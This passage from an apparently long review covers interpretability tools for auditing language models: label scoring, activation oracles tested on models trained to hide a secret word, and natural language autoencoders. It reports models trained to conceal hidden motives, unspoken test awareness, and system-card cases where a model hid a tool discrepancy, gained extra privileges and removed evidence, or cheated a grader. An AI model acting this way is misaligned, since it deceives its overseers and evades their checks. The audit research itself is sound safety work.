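If a scorer's score collapses when it is given another feature's label, the scorer must be using the label. Chen cut new texts at random positions, which removed the advantage of guessing the middle token. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, then had an average correlation of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. A score is evidence for a label only if it beats that rule's score and the score with a shuffled label does not.

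### Paying people to check labels

Human raters avoid the circularity of having one language model grade another's work, but they are expensive and make mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated the correlation between neurons' activations and people's judgments of whether an image contained a concept. Having three people check every image in the dataset would cost about $600 for one label.

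A small random sample often misses rare concepts. If one image in a thousand shows a lizard, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none. The researchers instead used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and gives them less weight, as Asiaee did with interventions. An image that is 20 times as likely to be picked counts for one twentieth as much. They favoured images where the neuron's activation was far from average and SigLIP, an image model that takes little compute to run, gave an unusual estimate of whether the concept was present. Importance sampling was about as accurate as random sampling while using a thirtieth of the images.

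Raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. For a rare concept, most "yes" answers can therefore be mistakes. The researchers combined the answers using Bayes' rule:

probability that the concept is present = *P*₁ × prior ÷ (*P*₁ × prior + *P*₀ × (1 − prior))

Here *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the probabilities of the raters' answers if the concept is present and if it is absent. With a prior of 1%, two "yes" answers give

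0.87² × 0.01 ÷ (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 31%

A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present. With a prior of 50% from SigLIP, the probability that it is present is 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates as priors cut the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five. Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of checking 1,000 labels from $108,000 to $720.

The calculation assumes that raters make errors independently and at the same rate on every image, which is doubtful for images that are hard for everyone. SigLIP also helped create the labels of the method that came first in the final comparison, which could have given that method an advantage, but the method still came first when the researchers used the same 1% prior for every image. Even its labels had average correlations of only 0.15 to 0.24 with the neurons' activations. The study covered neurons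 in two image classifiers, and checking labels for language models may require people to read much longer inputs.

### From a score to the chance of being right

No published study appears to map the scores of automated explanations to the measured chance that the explanations are correct. Huang and colleagues came closest, but they tested only explanations with high scores. Paulo and colleagues suggest using the probabilities that a scorer assigns to its answers as a measure of certainty, but those probabilities are about whether a feature is active in a particular text.

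Research on a related problem suggests that such a study would be useful. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw quality scores for a vision-language model's explanations of its answers. They made better decisions when the scores were better calibrated, and calibration error explained about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy. The comparison covered only four kinds of score, so that percentage is very uncertain.

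The study would first need a definition of "right". For example, a label could count as right if at least 90% of the texts that fit it activate the feature and at least 90% of the activating texts fit the label. Several features could still share a label that meets this standard. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled features and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Many of the features concerned grammar, so the overlap may be smaller in a random sample. But a user who wants to change one feature needs to know whether its label distinguishes it from similar ones. McCann proposes testing a label on texts that activate one of two similar features but not the other.

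The researchers would then need a random sample of features from every score level. For each feature, they would need texts that the labelling and scoring models had not seen: ordinary texts, texts that activate the feature weakly, and near misses such as "stop" without "don't". Several people would judge whether each text fits the label without knowing the label's score. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three experts showed only moderate to substantial agreement, so the data should include each person's judgments as well as the final verdict.

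If the researchers tested 400 labels in each of five score bands, a measured accuracy of 80% in one band would have a 95% interval of about 76% to 84%. They could use half the features to convert scores into probabilities and the other half to check the calibration. They would have to repeat this for each scoring method, and probably for each type of model and dictionary, because the same label can get a different score when the texts or the scorer change.

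## Tests of confidence against secrets planted in models

To find out how often a tool's claims are right, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They can create one by training a fact into a model, then test whether the tool recovers it. Researchers have tested activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, on models trained to conceal a secret word.

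### How an oracle receives activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model whose activations it would read. They used about a million examples, each pairing stored activations with a question and the desired answer. Some questions were about the model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and some required the oracle to give the words just before or after the stored activations.

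To use the oracle, a researcher runs a prompt through the model under study, called the target, and records its activations at one layer. The oracle's own prompt contains a placeholder token for each recorded activation, followed by the question. Near the start of the oracle's network, the software changes the oracle's activation *r* at each placeholder by adding the recorded activation *h*:

new activation = *r* + *s* × |*r*| × *h* ÷ |*h*|

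Here |*r*| and |*h*| are the lengths of the two vectors, and *s* is the injection strength, normally 1. If *r* has length 5 and *h* has length 200, the formula shrinks *h* to length 5 before adding it. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length. It then writes an answer like any other language model.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong. The oracles aren't trained to express uncertainty, so they usually give an answer even when their confidence is low.

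### A secret word as an answer key

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use knowledge without stating it. Some of these models give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. Because the researchers chose the word, they can grade an oracle's answer exactly, without a human or AI judge. If the prompt doesn't contain the word either, an oracle can't find it by reconstructing the text around the activations.

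In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used this task to compare five ways of assigning confidence to an oracle's answer. They tested oracles for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, four open models from Alibaba and Google. Each oracle read 20 target models, each with a different secret word. The researchers gave every target 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", and asked the oracle three versions of the question for each prompt, for a total of 6,000 samples per method and oracle. They took the activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt, before the target had written a hint.

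Without these activations, an oracle would get the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. With them, oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time, depending on the oracle and the method.

### Five ways to measure confidence

- Answer probability: the oracle writes its most likely answer, and the confidence is the probability it gave to the tokens of the answer word.
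- Answer agreement: the oracle answers the same question 20 times with some randomness, and the confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Torrielli and colleagues call this a bootstrap, although no data are resampled.
- Written number: after answering, the oracle writes how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Scored labels: the researchers calculate how probable the oracle finds each of five replies, from "very low" to "very high". In the version below, the confidence is the probability of "very high".
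- Forced choice: they calculate the probability of each of the 20 candidate words as the answer and divide by the total. The word with the largest share is the answer, and its share is the confidence.

The table gives the range of results across the four oracles, with the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.67–0.91 |
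| Answer agreement, temperature 1.0 | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.92–0.96 |

Forced choice was the most accurate method and the best at separating right answers from wrong ones on every oracle. At least 90% of the answers in its more confident half were right.

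The written confidence number did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 21.7% of the time, which gives an ECE of 0.783. On Qwen3.6-27B, wrong answers tended to get higher numbers than right ones (AUROC 0.40). In one example, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle wrote 100% after both a right and a wrong answer, while answer agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

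Scoring the labels by their probability recovered some of the information missing from the written confidence. The most likely label was nearly always "very high", but its probability tended to be higher when the answer was right. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the difference between written and scored confidence to chat models' tendency to write high confidence regardless.

Because the 6,000 samples come from only 20 words, with 300 samples sharing each target, the researchers also resampled whole words, prompts and questions together. Forced choice had a higher AUROC than answer probability and answer agreement in at least 98% of these resamples, so its lead doesn't depend on a few easy words.

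### Why free text loses accuracy

When the oracles answered in free text, 98% to 100% of their wrong answers named none of the 20 candidates. These answers were often "secret", "password", "yes" or blank. In 32% to 48% of these cases, forced choice among the candidates gave the right word from the same activations.

This happens because, in free text, the right word competes with every other possible answer. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 40%, the right word, "blue", 9%, and the other 19 candidates 3% in total. Its most likely free-text answer is "secret". In forced choice, only the 20 candidates count, so "blue" gets 9 ÷ 12, or 75%.

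On Qwen3-8B, 41.4% of the free-text answers were right and about 1% named a wrong candidate, so an answer that named any candidate was right about 97% of the time. Someone with the list of candidates could get most of the benefit of a confidence score by checking whether the answer is on it. This makes the test easier than an audit in which the oracle's mistakes look as plausible as its correct answers.

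Forced choice works only if the right word is on the list, which it always was in these tests. If "blue" were missing in the example above, a wrong candidate with a probability of 2% would get a confidence of 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. The method would also return a word for a model with no secret, because the candidates' confidences always add up to 100%.

Comparing an oracle's scores for different answers suits questions whose possible answers an auditor can list. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. The researchers compared the scores for "evaluation" and "deployment", then repeated the question with the options reversed, because an oracle may favour the option that comes last.

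### How temperature changes agreement

Answer agreement estimates the chance that another sample would repeat the most common answer, which may differ from the chance that this answer is right. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's choices are. If *p* is the probability of a token at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*).

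Suppose the oracle gives three one-token answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The expected agreement on the first answer is 60% at temperature 1, 78% at temperature 0.5 and 47% at temperature 2. The activations and the most likely answer are the same at all three temperatures, so the researcher can raise or lower the confidence without learning anything new about the target.

The table shows the ECE of answer agreement at several temperatures.

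| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.334 | 0.479 | 0.613 | 0.453 |
| 0.7 | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.338 | 0.260 |
| 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.054 | 0.131 |
| 2.0 | not run | 0.077 | 0.050 | not run |

At low temperatures the oracles repeated the same answers, right or wrong, so agreement was far too high. The best temperature differed between oracles. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 halved the ECE but also lowered accuracy from 22.5% to 17.2% and AUROC from 0.85 to 0.77.

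Torrielli and colleagues chose the temperature at which average agreement was closest to accuracy on a few words with known answers. With five labelled words, the ECE on the remaining words came close to the lowest at any temperature in the table. On Gemma-3-27B, it was 0.124, compared with 0.135 at the default temperature of 1.0 and 0.117 at the best one. The gain was larger where the default was poor. On Gemma-2-9B, using ten labelled words lowered the ECE from 0.177 at the default to 0.072. On Qwen3-8B, the default was already the best setting, so labels could not improve on it.

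Five labelled words can give a researcher 1,500 graded answers. Each word requires a target model trained to conceal it, and the researcher collects 300 samples per target.

### Recalibration for words the oracle has not been tested on

Researchers can also use labelled examples to recalibrate the other confidence scores. Torrielli and colleagues fitted Platt scaling and three similar methods on half of their data and tested them on the other half. They split the data once at random, so the same 20 words were in both halves, and once by word, with ten words for fitting and the other ten for testing. The table gives the ECE on Qwen3-8B before and after Platt scaling.

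| Method | Same words: before | Same words: after | New words: before | New words: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.258 | 0.018 | 0.172 | 0.128 |
| Answer agreement, temperature 1.0 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.094 |
| Written number | 0.579 | 0.009 | 0.691 | 0.219 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.423 | 0.026 | 0.525 | 0.152 |
| Forced choice | 0.081 | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.040 |

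When both halves contained the same words, the written number had the lowest ECE, although it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE was low because Platt scaling had converted it to the oracle's average accuracy. This failed on new words because the ten test words were harder than the ten used for fitting.

Recalibration made answer agreement slightly worse on new words. The oracle's accuracy ranged from 12% for "rock" to 83% for "moon", so ten words are a small sample of possible secrets. The result also depends on the oracle. On Qwen3.6-27B, recalibrating answer probability on ten words cut its ECE on the other words from 0.142 to 0.030.

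Once an auditor has enough labels to recalibrate a method, its ability to rank answers matters more than its original ECE. Answer probability ranks answers about as well as answer agreement does on most of the oracles, and it takes one generation instead of 20. But investigating a new secret is like the test on new words, and a hidden goal may differ from a secret word far more than "rock" differs from "moon".

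### An auditor with no list of candidates

An auditor looking for an unknown objective usually has no list of possible answers and no labelled examples. Torrielli and colleagues recommend answer agreement at temperature 1.0 here. Both answer agreement and answer probability had an AUROC above 0.66 on every oracle, so the auditor can use either to decide which answers to check first.

Even this recommendation relies partly on the list of 20 candidate words. The researchers reduced each sentence to one answer by taking the first candidate word in it, or the first word of the output if there was none. An auditor without the list would need another way to decide whether two sentences give the same answer, and could get different agreement figures.

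Ranking answers also can't help if the right one never appears. In 44% to 64% of samples, depending on the oracle, none of the 20 free-text answers named the secret word. Forced choice still identified it in about a quarter of these samples, so the activations contained information that repeated sampling had missed.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tested a stricter agreement rule on the secret-word task. They sampled ten answers per question and kept the most common one only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy was 46.6% without this filter. The filter kept answers to 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 questions, it would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard roughly 280 right ones. The filter is useful for finding a few reliable leads, but a rejected answer is little evidence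 that a model has no secret.

The choice of prompt and layer can matter more than the choice of confidence method. In a 2026 post, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues report that no oracle recovered any of the secret words when the activations came from prompts unrelated to the secret. The prompts in the main test all asked for the word or for a hint, and an auditor who doesn't know what a model conceals can't write such prompts. Torrielli and colleagues also chose the layer that gave the most right answers for three of their oracles. On Qwen3.6-27B, activations from halfway through the network gave only 6% accuracy.

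### Blind spots with high confidence

All four of these oracles were trained to read a version of the target that had no secret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, examined what happens without such a version. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each conceal one of five words, then trained a new oracle on each copy's activations. They expected each oracle to become especially good at reading its own model's secret.

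An oracle trained on a model with a secret became worse at finding that secret. For models trained to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still tell the words apart from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle but did not appear in its answer.

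Fornasiere and colleagues found the same pattern with models that had a fixation on submarines or a preference for Italian food. They suggest that the secret or preference is present in every training example but never affects the correct answer, so the oracle learns to ignore it. If so, the problem would be most serious for behaviour that a model acquires early in training, because there may be no earlier version of the model without it.

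The oracle's confidence gives little warning of this. Bersia and Gaintseva measured the entropy of its answer, which is low when one token has most of the probability. When models trained to refuse requests for the word were given such requests, the entropy averaged 5.7 for the original oracle and 0.2 for the oracles with a blind spot. An entropy of 0.2 means that one token has about 95% of the probability, so repeated samples would mostly agree whether or not the answer was right. The calibration figures from the main test therefore can't be applied to an oracle trained on a model that already has the behaviour under investigation.

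### Questions harder than a secret word

A one-word answer is also unusually easy to grade. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked oracles about the reasoning of Qwen3 models, and an AI judge classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is uncertain about its calculation" fits so many situations that the probability that it is right would mean little.

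They also designed tests in which reconstructing the nearby text would not help. In one, they gave a model word problems with or without a key piece of information and collected 54 neutral fragments of its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict for identical fragments from complete and incomplete problems in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It kept giving "10" and "12", whatever the problem, and an oracle that always gives the same number would have perfect answer agreement.

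The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge, since it is itself a capable language model. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations. The secret-word task already has such a baseline, the 5% ceiling, but most audit questions don't. Barez and colleagues also consider it an open problem whether such models explain activations or exploit shortcuts.

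The oracles did better with fixed options. An oracle chose the right one of four reasons why a model was about to change its approach 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the text at that point. This is consistent with the advantage of forced choice, but the test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

### Building better oracles

Some poor results may come from a bad cutoff. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. When they asked an oracle whether a model was being sycophantic, or bending its answer to please the user, the oracle's accuracy was 50%. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked sycophantic cases above others with an AUROC of 0.83. Researchers could use labelled examples to set a better cutoff. A bad cutoff may not explain the low AUROC of 0.60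 that Jakkli and colleagues reported on their own sycophancy test, because an AUROC calculated from the scores doesn't depend on a cutoff.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training. They wrote new questions about how a model's reasoning would continue, replaced web text with the model's own output, supplied activations from five layers, and doubled the injection strength. On their collection of tests, where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. A score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The new questions made the largest difference. They still describe invented details as frequent. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched simple probes but never clearly beat them. Torrielli and colleagues didn't test oracles trained with Bauer's changes, so the calibration of those oracles is unknown.

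Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use two models to interpret an activation. The first reconstructs the text behind the activation, and the second answers questions using only that reconstruction, which an auditor can read. They tested this method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, using the activation at the last token. An ordinary activation oracle produced a made-up patient name in 99% of cases, compared with 10% for the two-stage method. The two-stage method also rarely gave the right name (3%). It gave the patient's sex correctly 70% of the time, which is no better than with no information, compared with 99% for the oracle.

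A missing name does less harm than an invented one, because the auditor can see that the answer is missing. But the method learns to reconstruct text, and the secret-word task was designed so that the text doesn't contain the answer. Fewer invented details on patient notes are therefore weak evidence that the method would find a concealed word, or report less confidence when it couldn't.

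## Free-text explanations in audits of real models

An auditor has to give an activation oracle a question, but often doesn't know what to ask about a new model. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces several short passages of text about an activation without needing a question. Each passage can contain several claims. Anthropic has used NLAs in audits of its Claude models.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

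The method comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a vector. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*:

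loss = average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the first stage of training used guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts that stopped at random points and wrote what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the rebuilt activations typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the originals.

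In the second stage, the verbaliser writes new descriptions and is rewarded when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation accurately from them. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to what it learned in the first stage. In early experiments without the first stage, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

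### Why good reconstruction doesn't make each sentence true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a description that lists words that set off the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and interprets the activation as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right region of activation space. The reconstruction could be just as good if the interpretation were instead that the model was guessing the reader's social class. The reconstruction loss tests whether a description identifies an activation, and a description can do that without correctly explaining what the activation does.

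Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general result. Suppose the verbaliser writes "cat" wherever it would have written "dog" and the other way round, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before reading. Every rebuilt activation stays the same, but a human reader now gets false claims. If σ is any reversible rewriting of this kind, then

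(reconstructor after undoing σ) applied to (σ of the description) = reconstructor applied to the description

so no reconstruction score can detect the change. The proof doesn't show that trained NLAs use such codes, and the first stage of training makes a complete swap unlikely.

In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, researchers tested how much the first stage of training matters by training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B whose initial descriptions were deliberately false. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6%. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be much of what the reconstructor needed. The ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims also fell during the second stage of training, from 21% to 7.6%.

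### What the audits found and how they report it

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, and later found such examples.

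In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how dictionary features contribute to an output, confirmed the early calculation but didn't test the conclusion about deception.

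Developers report such findings in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) summarises two examples from Anthropic's system cards. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. NLA explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During training, Claude Opus 4.8 "appeared to reason" about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. The summary gives no probability for either interpretation. The Mythos transcript shows that the model removed the evidence, but the claim about its motive relies on the NLA.

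The wording also varies between publications. In a case where Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the descriptions "suggest" reasoning about how to mislead a grader. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says NLAs "revealed" that Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. A reader could take "revealed" to mean near certainty and "suggest" to mean anything from 30% to 80%. The announcement does add that NLA explanations can be wrong and that Anthropic looks for independent confirmation before fully trusting them.

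Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a hidden motive. The researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the model that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An AI auditor with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3%. NLAs can therefore produce useful leads, but the auditor still missed the motive in most attempts, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. The results also depended on the layer. Explanations from NLAs for a later layer included some of the model's odd preferences but not the idea that connected them.

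### How often the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text the model was reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and compared them with the text. About 64% of claims about the theme were right, versus 28% of those about a named person or thing and 24% of those about a detail. Many false claims were close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention.

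They then ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, which is why they advise looking for repeated themes and distrusting single details.

They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. The results were too noisy to settle whether a particular claim was true. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same order could also arise if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject.

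Descriptions from NLAs for open models contain even more errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check the claims of four NLAs that Anthropic had released. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA's description gave three different wrong names. Yet the descriptions contained enough correct information that a judge who saw only them could pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

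Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Neither result gives reason to expect fewer false claims when the reconstruction score improves.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstruction depends on individual claims. The audit used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions of web texts. Dingeto changed each claim to a false alternative, left the rest of the description alone, and calculated

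grounding of a claim = reconstruction score before the change − score after it

The score is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect reconstruction, and the original descriptions averaged 0.84. Only 2.1% of the claims had a grounding above 0.05, compared with 4.2% above 0.02 and 1.6% above 0.10. Reconstruction remained good after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depends far more on the general subject than on particular facts.

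Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound. A related control test looked for a topic that the activations were known to contain and detected it only 28% of the time. If the flipping test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%. A claim can also be true even if the reconstructor doesn't use it, so the result doesn't mean that 98% of the claims were false.

A claim can also be grounded but false. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial, template-based stories in which every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the two models developed private codes in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. That wording had little effect on a separately trained reconstructor, and the grounded share of claims that carried a code fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. A high grounding score from an NLA's own reconstructor therefore doesn't guarantee that a claim is true.

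### Telling a true account from a false one

A description full of errors may still be useful to an auditor if it helps her reject false accounts of the model. Denamganaï tested this with 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, and up to eight false versions of each account with one or two claims changed. Another language model, the judge, read the NLA's description and picked the account that best matched the description.

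The measure was an AUROC for ranking the true account above a false version. Some false versions are recognisable without any evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the judge a description from another conversation and treated that result as the floor:

gain = (AUROC − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the AUROC was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 26%. A judge who read the conversation itself had a gain of 99.7%, partly because a language model with access to the conversation had already removed false versions that it couldn't tell from the true account. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the judge's AUROC with the Qwen descriptions rose to 0.857. The descriptions are therefore useful for identifying the conversation but help little with its details. An activation oracle for Gemma, asked only to describe the text, gave a gain of 19%.

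Private codes between the verbaliser and its reconstructor don't explain most of this failure. For Qwen, a reconstructor from a different NLA distinguished true from false accounts about as well as the one trained with the verbaliser. For Gemma, the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser did better on the accounts as first written, but gains were low with both NLAs.

Because an auditor could simply read the conversation in these tests, Denamganaï also tested a question that the conversation can't settle, which was whether a hint had changed a model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint pointing to one option, such as a professor's opinion. Running the same question without the hint showed whether the answer had changed. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Once a shortcut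 based on knowing the right answers was removed, the judge gained no more than 8% from reading the descriptions.

Bazzani and Mossing used a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Performance improved during the first 100 training steps and then plateaued, even when they changed the training method. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. But Denamganaï's probe result suggests that, for at least one task, the information was present and the verbaliser left it out.

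### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and didn't mention any suspicion, but an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

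To measure this across transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description at each, and had a language model check whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. The checking model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Anthropic reports awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

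Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should change:

- Awareness was generally higher in evaluations than in ordinary use.
- It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way.
- Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic lowered awareness or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

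These checks support using the measure to compare conditions. Šekrst and Geld object that the checks don't show that the model believes anything. An activation that represented artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would also pass them. Some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness fit this reading. One referred to a "GPQA-style question". GPQA is a well-known science benchmark, and a model could recognise its style without concluding that someone is testing it.

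Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they have no evidence that the measure is calibrated and call the rule of one description in 50 arbitrary. Suppose each token in every transcript independently has a 1% chance of producing a description that mentions a test. Sampling 10 tokens would then flag about 10% of transcripts, sampling 50 about 40%, and sampling 200 about 87%, even though the model's state is the same in each case.

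The error rate in ordinary use is also uncertain. The measure flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts from inside the company, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as the approximate noise level and reported that awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. But the 95% interval for 2 out of 50 runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6% can't be distinguished from noise. The measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

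### Training methods that reduce false claims

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues proposed a different reward for the verbaliser. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible loss is

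2 − 2 × |average of the activations that fit the description|

which is 2 with or without the description. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. Ruling out two directions now improves the reward. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

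| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. With the new reward, the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the first stage of training, while the standard method raised it by up to 11 percentage points. Much of the improvement therefore comes from preventing that increase. The reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

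In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing added such a check. After 500 training steps on Qwen3-8B, they trained for 50 more with an extra reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which compared each description with the text and with several possible continuations. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, while the one rewarded throughout described a "likely university setting".

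Vaguer wording would be an improvement if it reflected weaker evidence, but the researchers measured only how vague the descriptions were, not whether the hedged claims were less often true. They also told Opus 4.8 not to score claims about the model's inner state, so those claims earned neither reward nor penalty. The NLA therefore received no direct training in accuracy on the claims that auditors can't check themselves.

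### Turning repetition into a probability

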